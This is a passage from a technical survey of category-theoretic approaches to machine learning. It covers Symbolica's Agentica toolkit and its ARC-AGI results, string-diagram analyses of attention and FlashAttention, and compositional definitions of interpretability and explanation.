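Symbolica seems to be continuing its research. Theo Guenais, an engineer who joined from Tesla at the start of 2026, describes the company as "research-first" in a Harvard SEAS alumni profile, *Theo Guenais, S.M. '20*. He says that its ambitions exceed what anyone can currently build, and that he spends most of his time on experiments for future products.

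The absence of a public model is weak evidence against categorical deep learning. Symbolica has commercial reasons to keep a proprietary design secret, and a small team that lost several of its theorists may never have given the theory a full trial. The absence is stronger evidence against Morgan's predictions, because a start-up with an architecture that clearly beat the transformer would have strong reasons to demonstrate it, and there is no public sign of one more than two years after the funding round. The five posts listed on Symbolica's blog in April 2026 are all about a different product, Agentica, rather than the promised coding assistant.

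### Agentica and the ARC-AGI scores

Agentica is a toolkit for building agents, programs that let a language model carry out a task over many steps. Symbolica announced its open-source release in *Beyond Code Mode* (December 2025). Many agents use tools by sending requests in a fixed format. To find the weather for a month, such an agent might write a separate request for each day. An Agentica agent instead writes a short program with a loop, runs it and keeps the results in memory for later steps. It can also start other agents and pass them the data they need.

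The programmer specifies the type of object an agent must return, such as a customer record. The agent can't finish until it returns one or reports an error, so other code can use the result safely. In March 2026 Symbolica added a version for people who don't program, which it announced in *Introducing Agentica* (2026). A user can describe a task in plain English, such as tracking flats to rent in San Francisco, and the service carries it out with "off-the-shelf models".

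Symbolica has tested the toolkit mainly on ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning benchmarks. In ARC-AGI-2, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The Agentica agent writes its guess as a Python function, runs it on the examples and revises it when the output is wrong. The agent can start up to nine others per attempt to explore different ideas. The program that sets this up is only 350 lines long.

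The table gives the results on the benchmark's 120 public tasks from Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026).

| Language model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per task, alone and with Agentica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 79.0% | 85.3% | $3.81, $6.94 |
| GPT 5.2 (OpenAI) | 53.3% (59.8% on a subset of 107 tasks) | 70.3% | $2.05, $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 28.2% | 49.6% | $1.37, $10.40 |

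Agentica improved all three models but made each more expensive to run, and the strongest model gained the least. For GPT 5.2, most of the gain probably came from letting the model run code in a persistent workspace. Symbolica notes that Chakravorty and colleagues had reached 68.3% with the same model in a similar Python environment, without letting agents start other agents.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with video games whose rules the player has to discover. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Agentica with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.1% on the day of release, completing 113 of 182 levels and 7 of 25 games. The run cost $1,005. The same model without the toolkit, at a higher reasoning setting, scored about 0.25% and cost $8,900. The toolkit made a much larger difference than on ARC-AGI-2, which shows that the software around a model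 can greatly affect its performance.

Symbolica's lead did not last. By July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 without such a toolkit, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The developers of Strands Agents, another general-purpose toolkit, then used it with Opus 5 and scored 99.95%, completing every level. A near-perfect result therefore didn't require Symbolica's software, but the scores don't show which toolkit is better, because the Strands developers used a stronger model than Symbolica had.

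Category theory had no visible part in any of these scores. The posts about Agentica's design and results don't mention it. Symbolica makes the connection only on its home page, where it calls types and composition "two of the fundamental building blocks of category theory" and says that Agentica uses both. Agentica does check that one agent's output has the right type for the next step, just as two morphisms compose only when the first ends at the object where the second starts. But typed programming languages have long done the same, and the toolkit involves no monads, algebras or weight tying. The models that solved the puzzles are large language models of the kind Morgan founded the company to replace.

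## Diagrams of attention: comparing variants and deriving GPU programs

Categorical deep learning classifies attention as a permutation-equivariant layer but doesn't derive its formula. Two other groups start from the formula and use string diagrams to analyze it. Researchers at Quantinuum have compared variants of attention this way, and Vincent Abbott and Gioele Zardini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have used the diagrams to work out how to compute attention quickly on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large neural networks.

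### Attention on two words

For each word, an attention layer computes a weighted average of the values. It multiplies the word's query by every key, which gives one score per key. It then applies softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides the results by their total, so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose each query, key and value for the text "river bank" is a single number. "River" has key 1.1 and value 8, "bank" has key 0 and value 4, and the query of "bank" is 1. The scores for "bank" are then 1.1 and 0, their exponentials are about 3 and 1, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The output for "bank" is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. Most of this comes from "river", which could help a model tell a riverbank from a financial bank. If the query of "river" is 0, both of its scores are 0 and its output is the plain average of the values, 6.

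In practice, queries, keys and values are lists of numbers. With one row per word in the matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of each key, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with it. A text of n words has n² scores, so doubling its length quadruples the size of the score table.

### Variants as rewrites

Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Anatomy of Attention*, draw attention as a string diagram with two additions. A dashed box marks contents that the network repeats in parallel, for example once per word, and a filled box marks a component that training can adjust. A diagram can show the size of every array or omit sizes. Crescenzi describes omitting them as climbing a ladder of abstraction, because an engineer needs sizes to implement an architecture but not to understand it.

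Some of their rewriting rules are equations, which leave the function unchanged. Linear attention, a cheaper variant, shows how these work. It replaces the exponential of q · k with φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a fixed function. For two words with single-number values, the weighted sum before normalisation is then

(φ(q) · φ(k₁))v₁ + (φ(q) · φ(k₂))v₂ = φ(q) · (φ(k₁)v₁ + φ(k₂)v₂)

The bracket on the right doesn't contain the query, so the network can compute it once and use it for every word. The work now grows in proportion to n instead of n². In the diagram, the regrouping applies the associative law for matrix multiplication three times. It doesn't change what the layer computes, although the choice of φ does.

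The other rules, called expressivity reductions, do change the function. They treat a trainable box as a universal approximator, able to imitate any function with the same input and output types, so any diagram with those types can replace it. For example, a trainable box N(x) can become N(x) + x, which adds a residual connection. Khatri and colleagues prove that these substitutions are consistent with their notation for parallel repetition.

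Khatri and colleagues use the rules to retrace how the transformer's attention could have developed from an earlier form, which Bahdanau and colleagues had added to a recurrent translation network. They discard the recurrent connections and choose the scaled product of query and key as the scoring function. One step follows neither kind of rule, because it rewires the diagram to feed in the input text instead of the hidden states. They present this as a plausible route, not a rigorous explanation.

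They also draw a family tree of attention variants that starts from a general "primordial attention". One branch varies how the layer compares queries with keys, another restricts which words can attend to which, and a third favours words within a bell-shaped window. The tree is useful, but it depends on the choice of ancestor. If the ancestor were a single trainable box from input to output, it could turn into any of these designs, but also into many unrelated to attention.

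### Fourteen recombinations

Khatri and colleagues then asked whether the structure of attention affects how well a model performs. They split standard attention into two components, one that computes the weights and one that applies them to the values, and split linear attention in the same way. A fifth component merges two streams of data with a small trainable network. They listed every way to combine up to five of these components, allowing repeats, into a diagram that takes one sequence and returns one sequence.

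Many of the combinations were redundant. The researchers removed any that only ran simpler ones in succession, and used two rewriting rules to find diagrams with unnecessary trainable parts. This left 14 mechanisms, including the two originals.

They built a small transformer with one to five layers around each mechanism and trained it to predict the next word on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They scored the models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. All 14 mechanisms performed similarly, and the gap between the best and worst was smaller than the variation in any one mechanism's score across training settings.

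One new mechanism, M11, did slightly better than standard attention, which came second. M11's best perplexity was 76.16, close to the 78.4 of an LSTM from 2014 and far worse than the 54.55 of Transformer-XL from 2019. The lead is too small to show that M11 is a useful new design, and Khatri and colleagues say the result would need to be reproduced at scale.

They offer two interpretations. Perhaps any expressive way of exchanging information between words is enough, in which case popular accounts based on queries and keys don't explain why transformers work. Or perhaps structure matters, and a computer search through much larger mechanisms would find better ones.

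The experiment supports the first interpretation only for short texts. The models processed 35 words at a time. In each attention head (one of several copies of the mechanism that run in parallel), linear attention summarises the text in a table of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, while the keys and values of 35 words contain only 8,960. For a book, the keys and values would contain far more numbers than the table. Every mechanism included some form of attention, so the comparison doesn't show how much the models gained from passing information between words at all.

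The diagrams made the search systematic, and the experimental results give little reason to prefer a new form of attention for its accuracy. The forms can still differ greatly in speed.

### Why moving data takes time

A GPU has a large, slow memory and many small, fast ones next to the cores that do the arithmetic. According to figures cited in *FlashAttention on a Napkin* (Abbott and Zardini, 2024), computing power has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of the large memory has grown by a factor of only 1.6. Many programs therefore spend much of their time waiting for data.

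Standard attention computes the score table, writes it to slow memory, reads it back for softmax, writes out the weights, and reads those back to average the values. For 4,000 words and keys of length 128, the table has 16 million entries. These four reads and writes move 64 million numbers, while the queries, keys, values and outputs add only about 2 million.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes the same function in blocks and never stores the full table in slow memory. It can run about six times as fast as the standard PyTorch version. Hugging Face's *FlashAttention* (2026) describes it as the default implementation for training and running models. But engineers needed three versions over three years to exploit the available hardware, and Abbott and Zardini wanted a quicker, more systematic way to derive such programs.

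### FlashAttention from a diagram

In these diagrams, each wire represents one dimension of an array, such as the words in a text, and its colour shows which memory holds the array. Data moves between memories wherever the colour changes. The total amount of data moved is the sum of the sizes of the arrays that change colour, and the fast memory needed is at least the size of the largest column in the fast-memory colour.

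The diagram also shows how to divide the work among cores. When a wire passes an operation without entering it, the operation runs separately for each position along that wire, so different cores can process different blocks of positions. In attention, the queries can be divided this way because the output for "bank" doesn't depend on the output for "river".

The keys and values are harder, because each output depends on all of them. A core can still take them a few at a time if it can update a partial result as new data arrives. Abbott and Zardini call an operation streamable if it can be computed this way. Softmax followed by the weighted average is streamable because its output has a fixed size, but softmax alone isn't, because it returns one weight for every word and its output grows with the text.

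The core keeps three things: the largest score so far, the total of the exponentials and the weighted sum of the values. It subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials, which keeps the numbers from becoming too large. Suppose it reads "bank" before "river" when computing the output for "bank":

| Word read | Score | Value | Largest score | Total | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
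| bank | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| river | 1.1 | 8 | 1.1 | 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 | 4/3 + 8 = 28/3 |

When the largest score rises to 1.1, the core multiplies its old total and sum by e^(−1.1), or about 1/3, before adding the new word. Dividing 28/3 by 4/3 gives 7, the same answer as before.

Abbott and Zardini extend this to the whole of attention with their fusion theorem. It states that a streamable operation stays streamable when other operations are added before or after it, or when it is repeated along another wire, as long as the streamed wire remains. To derive FlashAttention, they put the multiplication of queries and keys in front, repeat the combined operation for every query, and divide the queries among the cores.

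Relabelling the wires with block sizes also lets us predict how many numbers have to be moved. With 4,000 words split into 10 groups of 400 queries, each group has to load all the keys and values, about 1 million numbers. That makes about 10 million for the 10 groups, and the queries and outputs add another million, for a total of 11 million instead of 66 million.

The same model predicts that halving the bytes used to store each number could make attention up to four times faster when data movement limits its speed. Each number takes half as long to move, and twice as many fit in fast memory, so the cores reload the keys and values half as often.

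### Predicted and measured speeds

The 2024 paper then designs a program for a simplified model of Nvidia's H100 GPU. It assigns each operation to a type of core, chooses block sizes that the hardware accepts, and counts the clock cycles for each step. The table compares the predicted speed with published measurements of FlashAttention-3, in trillions of operations per second.

| Program | Precision | Speed | Hardware maximum | Kind of result |
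|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott and Zardini's design | Mixed 8-bit and 16-bit | 1,320 | – | Predicted ideal |
| FlashAttention-3 | 16-bit | 740 | 989 | Measured |
| FlashAttention-3 | 8-bit | 1,200 | 1,980 | Measured |

The predicted figure doesn't show that the new design is faster, because it assumes that the fastest cores never wait. The figures being compared also use different precisions, and the paper reports no measurements of the new design. Abbott and Zardini acknowledge that FlashAttention-3 stores fewer intermediate results by handling data inside these cores in a way their diagrams can't yet express.

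The model is more useful as a source of hypotheses. FlashAttention-3 reaches 75% of the hardware's maximum speed in 16-bit precision and 60% in 8-bit. Abbott and Zardini show that softmax taking about 66% longer than its ideal time would explain both figures. But they made this assumption after seeing the measurements, and they suggest that inefficiency with small blocks could be the cause instead.

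Later engineering is consistent with softmax being a bottleneck. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the matrix multiplication cores are twice as fast, but the units that compute exponentials are no faster. To compensate, *FlashAttention-4* (2026) computes exponentials in software, among other changes, and reaches 71% of the maximum speed. This doesn't test the 66% estimate, which was for a different chip.

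*Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (Abbott and Zardini, 2026) reports that the techniques of the 2024 paper have since produced algorithms for other attention variants. One of these, spherical attention (2025), replaces softmax with a simpler normalisation that needs no exponentials. The diagrams suggested this change, and the algorithm can still process keys and values in blocks. On an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, the spherical attention program ran about as fast as FlashAttention and 3.6 times as fast as PyTorch.

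This is stronger evidence for the method than rederiving FlashAttention, because the diagrams contributed to a new design. But spherical attention computes a different function, so its value also depends on how well models learn with it. The 14 recombinations suggest that changing attention's form may reduce accuracy only slightly on short texts, although none of them used spherical attention.

### Training objectives as diagrams

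Diagrams can also specify what a network should learn. *A Pattern Language for Machine Learning Tasks* (Fan, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) expresses a training objective as a set of equations between diagrams. For an autoencoder, which compresses data and then restores it, the equation is decode(encode(x)) = x, and training reduces the difference between the two sides.

They use this language to define a new task, manipulation, which edits one attribute of an image and leaves the rest alone. One network, *get*, reads the attribute, and another, *put*, changes it. If the attribute is a shape's colour, the equations require that *get* reads the colour correctly, that it reads blue after *put* has made the shape blue, that setting a shape to its existing colour changes nothing, and that changing the colour and then changing it back restores the original image. Database researchers had developed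 similar rules for updating records.

The trained networks recoloured simple shapes, turned handwritten digits into other digits in a similar style, and added or removed smiles in photographs of faces. They also produced intermediate smiles, although the training labels recorded only whether a person was smiling. The evidence is mostly example images. Fan and colleagues say that none of the results is state of the art, and they leave open how hard such networks would be to train at a larger scale.

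Fan and colleagues also prove that an ideal solution to a stricter version of the task would solve the task of CycleGAN, an established method for translating between two classes of images. They add that the stricter version rules out a flaw that CycleGAN permits, in which each translation also mirrors the image, but this is wrong when there are only two labels. The stricter version adds a rule that two edits in a row must give the same result as the last edit alone. Suppose put mirrors a face whenever it changes the expression. Adding a smile to a serious face and then removing it mirrors the face twice, which restores the original. Asking only for "no smile" also leaves the original unchanged, so the rule holds despite the mirroring. The mistake is in a comment after the proof, and the paper does not use a diagram to check the reasoning there.

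### How much of this is category theory?

A sceptic could say that these diagrams are good notation with little category theory in them. In MIT's *Designing a new way to optimize complex coordinated systems*, Zardini describes the diagram language as heavily based on category theory, but the 2024 paper leaves out the categorical description. Ordinary algebra is enough to explain FlashAttention. *Learning FlashAttention the Hard Way* (Trifonov, 2026) treats the three running quantities as a triple. Merging triples is associative, so a GPU can process blocks separately and combine the results afterwards.

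The best reply is that a reliable derivation needs checked rewriting rules as well as notation, because the rules guarantee that the program from a redrawn diagram computes the same function. For example, the proof of the fusion theorem uses an elementary piece of category theory, the functor law from the batching example. Under this law, repeating two operations together along a wire is the same as repeating each one and then composing them.

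Abbott and Zardini's 2026 paper shows that a more careful theory helps with random operations. Its rules let a derivation swap the order of copying and a deterministic operation, but not the order of copying and a random one such as dropout, a common training technique that sets some numbers to zero at random.

The paper also gives the diagrams a formal definition that a computer can process, which the earlier versions lacked. Its software, written in Python and TypeScript, can describe and draw the large language model DeepSeek-V3, and can convert models into hypergraphs for rewriting. The paper demonstrates compiling a transformer into a working PyTorch program. It leaves detailed modelling of computational resource use to future work, so the software doesn't yet automatically derive fast GPU programs like FlashAttention.

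The categorical rules could matter most for a compiler that searches through thousands of possible rewrites, because it needs rules that are correct every time. An engineer can check a short derivation like FlashAttention's by hand. For now, the diagrams are a useful tool for people designing GPU programs, and spherical attention is the best evidence that they can lead to something new.

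## Compositional models and the definition of an interpretation

Diagrams of attention can show how a layer computes its output and how much data it moves, but not what its queries, keys and values mean. Tull and colleagues aim to define when the parts of a model have meanings. Their paper addresses explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI models' decisions understandable.

Most XAI methods are post hoc, meaning they explain a trained model by studying how it behaves. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that most affected an image classifier's output. Tull and colleagues share the doubts of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that such a map shows which part of an image the network uses but not how the network uses it. For the same photograph, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look much alike.

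### From quantum circuits to AI models

Bob Coecke, one of the paper's five authors, helped found categorical quantum mechanics in 2004 with Samson Abramsky, when they used categories to describe quantum protocols. Researchers in quantum physics have a good reason to study how processes combine, because separate descriptions of two entangled particles cannot add up to a description of the pair. Quantum programs are also circuits, so they are naturally drawn as diagrams. Gauderis and colleagues describe this kind of physics as moving attention from isolated components to their interactions.

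A trained network presents a similar problem, because someone can know every weight and still not understand what the whole network does. But the analogy is only partial. In an ordinary network, the state of several wires is the list of their values, so a description of the parts is complete. The network is hard to understand because nobody knows what those parts mean.

### The formal definition

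A compositional model has three ingredients:

- The signature lists the model's wires and boxes, along with any equations between diagrams that the model must satisfy. Every diagram that someone could draw from this list is a morphism in the structure category, S.
- The semantics category, C, contains the possible implementations. For neural networks, C is **NN**.
- The representation functor, ⟦−⟧, runs from S to C and gives every diagram an implementation.

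The signature of the house-price network has three wires, two boxes and no equations. Its structure category contains the diagram of the network and many diagrams the network doesn't use, such as two copies of f side by side. Because a functor preserves composition, choosing the functions ⟦f⟧ and ⟦g⟧ determines the implementation of every diagram. Tull and colleagues take this definition from categorical logic, where it dates from the 1960s.

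An interpretation adds a collection H of terms that people understand, and it has an abstract part and a concrete part. The abstract interpretation, I_A, gives meanings to wires and boxes, so a wire might stand for the brightness of an image. The concrete interpretation, I_C, gives meanings to values and functions, for example that 0 on this wire means dark and 1 means bright. The meaning of a value depends on its wire, since 0.5 could be a medium brightness on one wire and a medium size on another.

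Both parts can be partial, leaving some of the model unexplained. Where both apply to a box f, they must agree:

I_A(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧)

The box must therefore have the same meaning as the function that implements it. If every wire and box has an abstract interpretation, Tull and colleagues call the model compositionally interpretable. They consider the interpretation stronger if it also covers the values on every wire. Interpreting these values can be hard for quantum models. A quantum bit might stand for colour, but its possible states form a ball, and it is rarely obvious what each point should mean.

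### A decision tree and a neural network

One of the paper's examples is a small decision tree that predicts how many bicycles people will rent on a given day. The tree first checks whether at most 400 days have passed since the start of 2011. If so, it checks whether at most 100 have passed. If more than 400 have passed, it checks whether the temperature is at least 11 degrees. Each of the four paths ends in a fixed prediction.

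Every box in a string diagram runs, but a decision tree follows only one branch, so each wire carries the day's data and a marker that is 1 if the branch applies and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the four predictions are 1,700 and 3,400 for early and later days in the first period, and 5,800 and 4,000 for warm and cold days after it. On day 450, with a temperature of 8 degrees, the first question's box sends a 0 to the "100 days" branch, so both of that branch's predictions return 0. The temperature branch receives a 1, and its "warm" prediction returns 0 while its "cold" prediction returns 4,000. A box at the top adds the four results to give 4,000.

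The table compares the wires of this tree with those of the house-price network.

| Wire | Abstract interpretation | Concrete interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Tree: day | Days since 2011 began | 450 means 450 days |
| Tree: temperature | Temperature that day | 8 means 8 degrees |
| Tree: marker | Whether the branch applies | 1 means yes, 0 means no |
| Tree: output | Expected rentals | 4,000 means 4,000 bicycles |
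| Network: inputs | Floor area, age, distance to the station | 80 means 80 square metres, and so on |
| Network: two intermediate numbers | None | None |
| Network: output | Price | 300,000 means 300,000 euros |

The tree's boxes also have meanings, since each one tests an easily understood condition, returns a prediction or adds numbers, so the tree's interpretation is complete. The network's interpretation covers only the inputs and outputs. The network's boxes f and g have no meaning beyond "first layer" and "second layer", because nobody knows what the numbers between them represent.

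A researcher could fill the gap by labelling the first intermediate number "convenience of location". This label would satisfy the definition even if the neuron gave distance a weight of zero and responded only to floor area. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that their definition isn't fully formal, because it doesn't specify which terms count as human-friendly, and they leave that choice to the people using the model. Gauderis and colleagues point out that calling a component "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial. They also require that someone could use a component's description to reconstruct, at least approximately, what it does.

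Transformers are in a similar position to the house-price network. Tull and colleagues diagram a transformer's encoder in enough detail to show the maps that produce its queries, keys and values. The input words have concrete interpretations, but the internal components typically have none at the outset. Later analysis may supply some. For instance, researchers have argued that individual attention heads sometimes pick up grammatical features, and convincing evidence of this would add a label to the diagram.

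Researchers usually regard linear models and decision trees as interpretable only if they are small. Tull and colleagues treat size as separate from interpretability. In their view, a huge rule-based model is still interpretable if each rule makes sense, although its users may need software to trace a decision. A tree with a million leaves would meet their definition, but it would fail another common standard, which requires that a person be able to contemplate the entire model at once.

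### No-influence arguments

A complete interpretation gives the meaning of every part of a model, but doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer. The simplest way to explain an answer is to show which inputs could not have affected it.

Many of the paper's examples use DisCoCirc, a language model design that turns a text into a circuit with nouns as wires and other words as boxes. In "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire", the box for "hired" acts on the wires for Alice and Bob, and the box for "spoke to" then acts on the wires for Alice and Claire. To study Bob's final state, one discards the final states of Alice and Claire. These are the only outputs of the "spoke to" box, so one can delete the box. Claire's wire then has no connection to Bob's, which proves that her initial state can't influence his final state.

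Suppose, for example, that each person's state is a single number and each verb replaces the states of the two people it connects with their sum. If Alice starts at 1, Bob at 2 and Claire at 5, "hired" moves Alice and Bob to 3, and "spoke to" then moves Alice and Claire to 8. Changing Claire's initial state to 50 leaves Bob at 3, but changing Bob's to 4 moves Claire to 10, because Bob influences Claire through Alice.

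The argument uses only the wiring, so it holds for whatever weights training produces. It does not help with the house-price network, because every input reaches both neurons and both neurons feed into the price. Tull and colleagues say this is typical of neural networks, where an input may have a weak effect but rarely has none.

The guarantee can also be a drawback. If the text continued with "Claire told Alice that the company had closed", that would be relevant to whether Bob still had a job. But the new box would act only on Claire's and Alice's states, so the model couldn't use the sentence to update Bob's. Tull and colleagues accept that this behaviour suits texts that report events in order and may not suit others.

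### Diagram surgery

Another way to explain an answer is to change part of the diagram and see what happens. In one of the paper's models, the season determines how much rain falls and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler together determine how wet the ground is, which determines how slippery it is.

Suppose the model predicts 1 mm of rain in summer and turns the sprinkler on, which adds 4 mm. If slipperiness is a tenth of the total, it is 0.5. Surgery can cut the wire from the season to the sprinkler and fix the sprinkler at "off" while the season is still summer. The total then drops to 1 mm and slipperiness to 0.1, so most of the original prediction came from the sprinkler. Changing the input couldn't establish this, because a different season might change both the rain and the sprinkler.

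Surgery can also replace a box. If the question "Is Bob employed?" follows the text about Alice, Bob and Claire, one can replace "hired" with "fired" and check that the answer changes from yes to no. One could run a similar test on a chatbot by editing the text, but the circuit leaves less of the model to test because a no-influence argument has already excluded Claire.

If a wire has no meaning, researchers can copy its values into a separate classifier, a technique known as probing. In a recurrent network that reads film reviews, for example, the classifier could label the hidden state positive or negative after each word. Researchers can probe existing networks, but the classifier may detect information that the network never uses.

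Surgery establishes facts about the model, which may not hold in the world. Turning off the real sprinkler would make the real ground less slippery only if the garden works as the diagram describes. In an example from Tull and colleagues, a bank tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with a salary £5,000 higher and two pets. This could be true of the bank's model, but buying two pets wouldn't make the applicant any more likely to repay, and would only exploit a flaw in the model.

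### Rewrite explanations

A rewrite explanation is a proof that a diagram equals its answer. Each step replaces part of the diagram using an equation, and every part that appears in those equations must have a meaning.

In rule-based models, this amounts to following the rules. One of the paper's examples is a decision list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. Its first rule covers men aged 18 to 20, and its second covers people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. For a 22-year-old with two prior offences, the first rule returns 0 and both conditions of the second are true, so the diagram reduces to "predict arrest".

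More interesting cases use equations about what words do. Tull and colleagues give the example of a text that puts Bob in the kitchen and Claire in the garden, adds that Alice follows Bob, and then asks where Alice is. Suppose two equations hold. After one person follows another, both are in the same place. After someone enters a place, asking where they are returns that place. The proof then has three steps:

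1. The sentence about Claire acts on a wire that doesn't influence Alice or Bob, so one can delete it.
2. By the first equation, "Where is Alice?" has the same answer as "Where is Bob?"
3. By the second equation, the answer is the kitchen.

This guarantee depends on how well the model satisfies the equations. Tull and colleagues suggest three ways to obtain them. A designer could build them into the model, training could penalise the model for breaking them, or researchers could test a trained model and find that they hold.

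If the designer builds the rules into the model, the equations hold exactly. Each person's wire would have a separate part for location, and "follows" would discard Alice's location and replace it with a copy of Bob's. The proof would then work for texts of any length, but its central steps would depend on the designer's rules, not on anything the model had learned.

Learned boxes will usually satisfy the equations only approximately, and the errors can grow. Suppose the kitchen and the garden are 10 metres apart, and a trained "follows" box places the follower up to 0.1 metres from the person ahead. If Alice follows Bob, Dan follows Alice, and so on, the total error after 50 followers could reach 5 metres. That is halfway to the garden, so we can no longer prove which room the last person is in. If each box also doubled the error it received, the possible error would be 0.1 metres after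 the first follower, 0.3 after the second and 6.3 after the sixth. Tull and colleagues therefore require a measure of approximation that composition respects. Even then, checking an equation on a thousand texts gives evidence, but not proof, that it holds in general.

Some approximate facts about a model can't be combined. For example, a black-box model might describe employed homeowners as reliable and recommend loans for applicants described as reliable. It doesn't follow that it will recommend loans for employed homeowners, because nothing connects its behaviour on the two kinds of input. In a recurrent network, one could compare hidden states instead. If reading "employed homeowner" leaves the network in almost the same state as reading "reliable", the inference holds as long as later steps don't magnify the difference.

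A valid proof also doesn't show that an answer is correct. If Alice follows Bob on social media, the same equations still lead to the conclusion that she is in the kitchen. Tull and colleagues call rewrite explanations the most speculative of their proposals. Their examples are toy models, and they say no one has yet shown that the method is useful in practice for anything richer than rules and linear formulas.

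### Rival definitions

Other researchers have used category theory to define explanations rather than interpretations. *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) and its conference version by the same team (Giannini, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2024) model an explainer as a process that takes data and parameters and returns both a prediction and an explanation. The explanation must be a set of sentences in a formal language, or an assignment of meaning to such sentences. For an image classifier, one such sentence might be "anything that flies and isn't an animal is a plane."

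The definition lets us compare explanations by what their languages can express. For example, a saliency map and a bar chart of feature importance look different, but Giannini and colleagues show that both only assign a degree of relevance to each item in a list, so one can convert either into the other. However, the definition doesn't require an explanation to be true. An explainer that returned the sentence about planes for every photograph, including photographs of cats, would still qualify. Tull and colleagues' definition has the same gap, because it doesn't require labels to be correct.

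Their classification of methods isn't entirely consistent either. The formula for a post-hoc explainer includes the parameters of the model under study and the formula for a model-agnostic explainer doesn't, yet the paper places surrogate models, which imitate a black box using simpler rules, in both groups. In a follow-up, *Categorical Explaining Functors* (2025), Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues aim to ensure that logical explanations of black-box models are coherent.

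Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, want a definition that researchers can test. They criticise earlier theories, including both the one by Tull and colleagues and the one by Giannini and colleagues, for offering neither a way to verify that a model is interpretable nor principles for designing one. They propose four conditions:

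- A user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and letting the user predict must give the same answer as running the model and translating its output. This is a commuting square like the one for equivariance.
- The model keeps only the information that matters for the task. To tell cats from dogs, it can discard the brightness of individual pixels.
- The translation preserves concepts. Translating "black" as "noir" picks out the same objects, but translating it as "un" doesn't.
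- The model has a form that the user can reason about.

Their example for the last condition is a model that answers yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A student who thinks only in linear formulas can't reproduce it. Any linear score has the same total over (0, 0) and (1, 1) as over (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it can't be low for both of the first two and high for both of the others. A researcher who can subtract an extra term when both inputs are 1 can reproduce the model, so it is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

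*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), an earlier paper, used only the first condition as its definition. But checking every input is impossible for all but the smallest models. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. Barbiero and colleagues wrongly say that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰, but 10³⁰ is still far too many to check. Their second condition is meant to reduce the problem to a manageable number of concepts.

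These conditions demand more than a complete set of labels, and they would rule out a false label if it led the user to wrong predictions. But they assume that someone already knows which forms of model the user can reason about, which may be hard to establish when the users are real people. They also exclude much of current interpretability research. For example, sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many simpler features, fail the last condition because the mappings from those features to the output can take any form.

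Gauderis and colleagues consider such strict conditions natural for designing interpretable models but hard to apply to black boxes, which may not satisfy them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also objects that the theory doesn't explain how breaking a condition would cause an existing method to fail, and that preferring structure that people find natural could lead researchers to overlook other structure that affects a model's behaviour. The second objection applies to any interpretation whose terms people choose in advance.

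### Models built to be interpreted and models in use

The main weakness of Tull and colleagues' framework is that it helps most with models that are already understandable. It can express a full explanation of a decision tree, but for a transformer it gives an unlabelled diagram, and its three kinds of explanation become much weaker.

Tull and colleagues agree that a method for labelling trained networks in enough detail would arguably solve the main problems of explainable AI, but they doubt that one will appear. They argue that there is no particular reason for networks to use human concepts, and that training techniques such as dropout discourage networks from storing a concept in one place. Shone and Dunlap's evidence that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once is a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic, but a single concept could still depend on many neurons even if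 each neuron contributes to only one concept.

Their main reply is that in high-stakes areas such as bail, lending and medicine, developers should build an interpretable model for the task and accept the extra cost. They rely on Rudin's finding that simple models often perform as well as complex ones when the data consist of naturally meaningful features. According to Rudin, the short decision list for predicting arrests matches the proprietary system COMPAS, which serves the same purpose. Rudin adds that a 10% error rate in post-hoc explanations may be unacceptable when someone's freedom is at stake.

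This reply works well for decisions based on a table of facts about a person. It is much weaker for systems that work with text or images, where a single word or pixel seldom has a useful meaning on its own and no comparable decision list exists. For these systems, Tull and colleagues offer the less demanding option of showing that a network behaves approximately like an interpretable model, for instance through causal abstraction, which relates detailed causal models to simpler ones.

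Obtaining the structure is the harder problem. An expert can specify it for a bail decision, but a model given raw data would have to learn both its variables and how they connect. Tull and colleagues call this "a holy grail for structured AI" and don't claim to have solved it. They think it naive to expect a model to learn human concepts without human guidance, but hope to minimise that guidance. Language is an easier case because a parser can extract a text's grammar and turn it into a string diagram before training.

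## DisCoCirc: trained models made of word-sized parts

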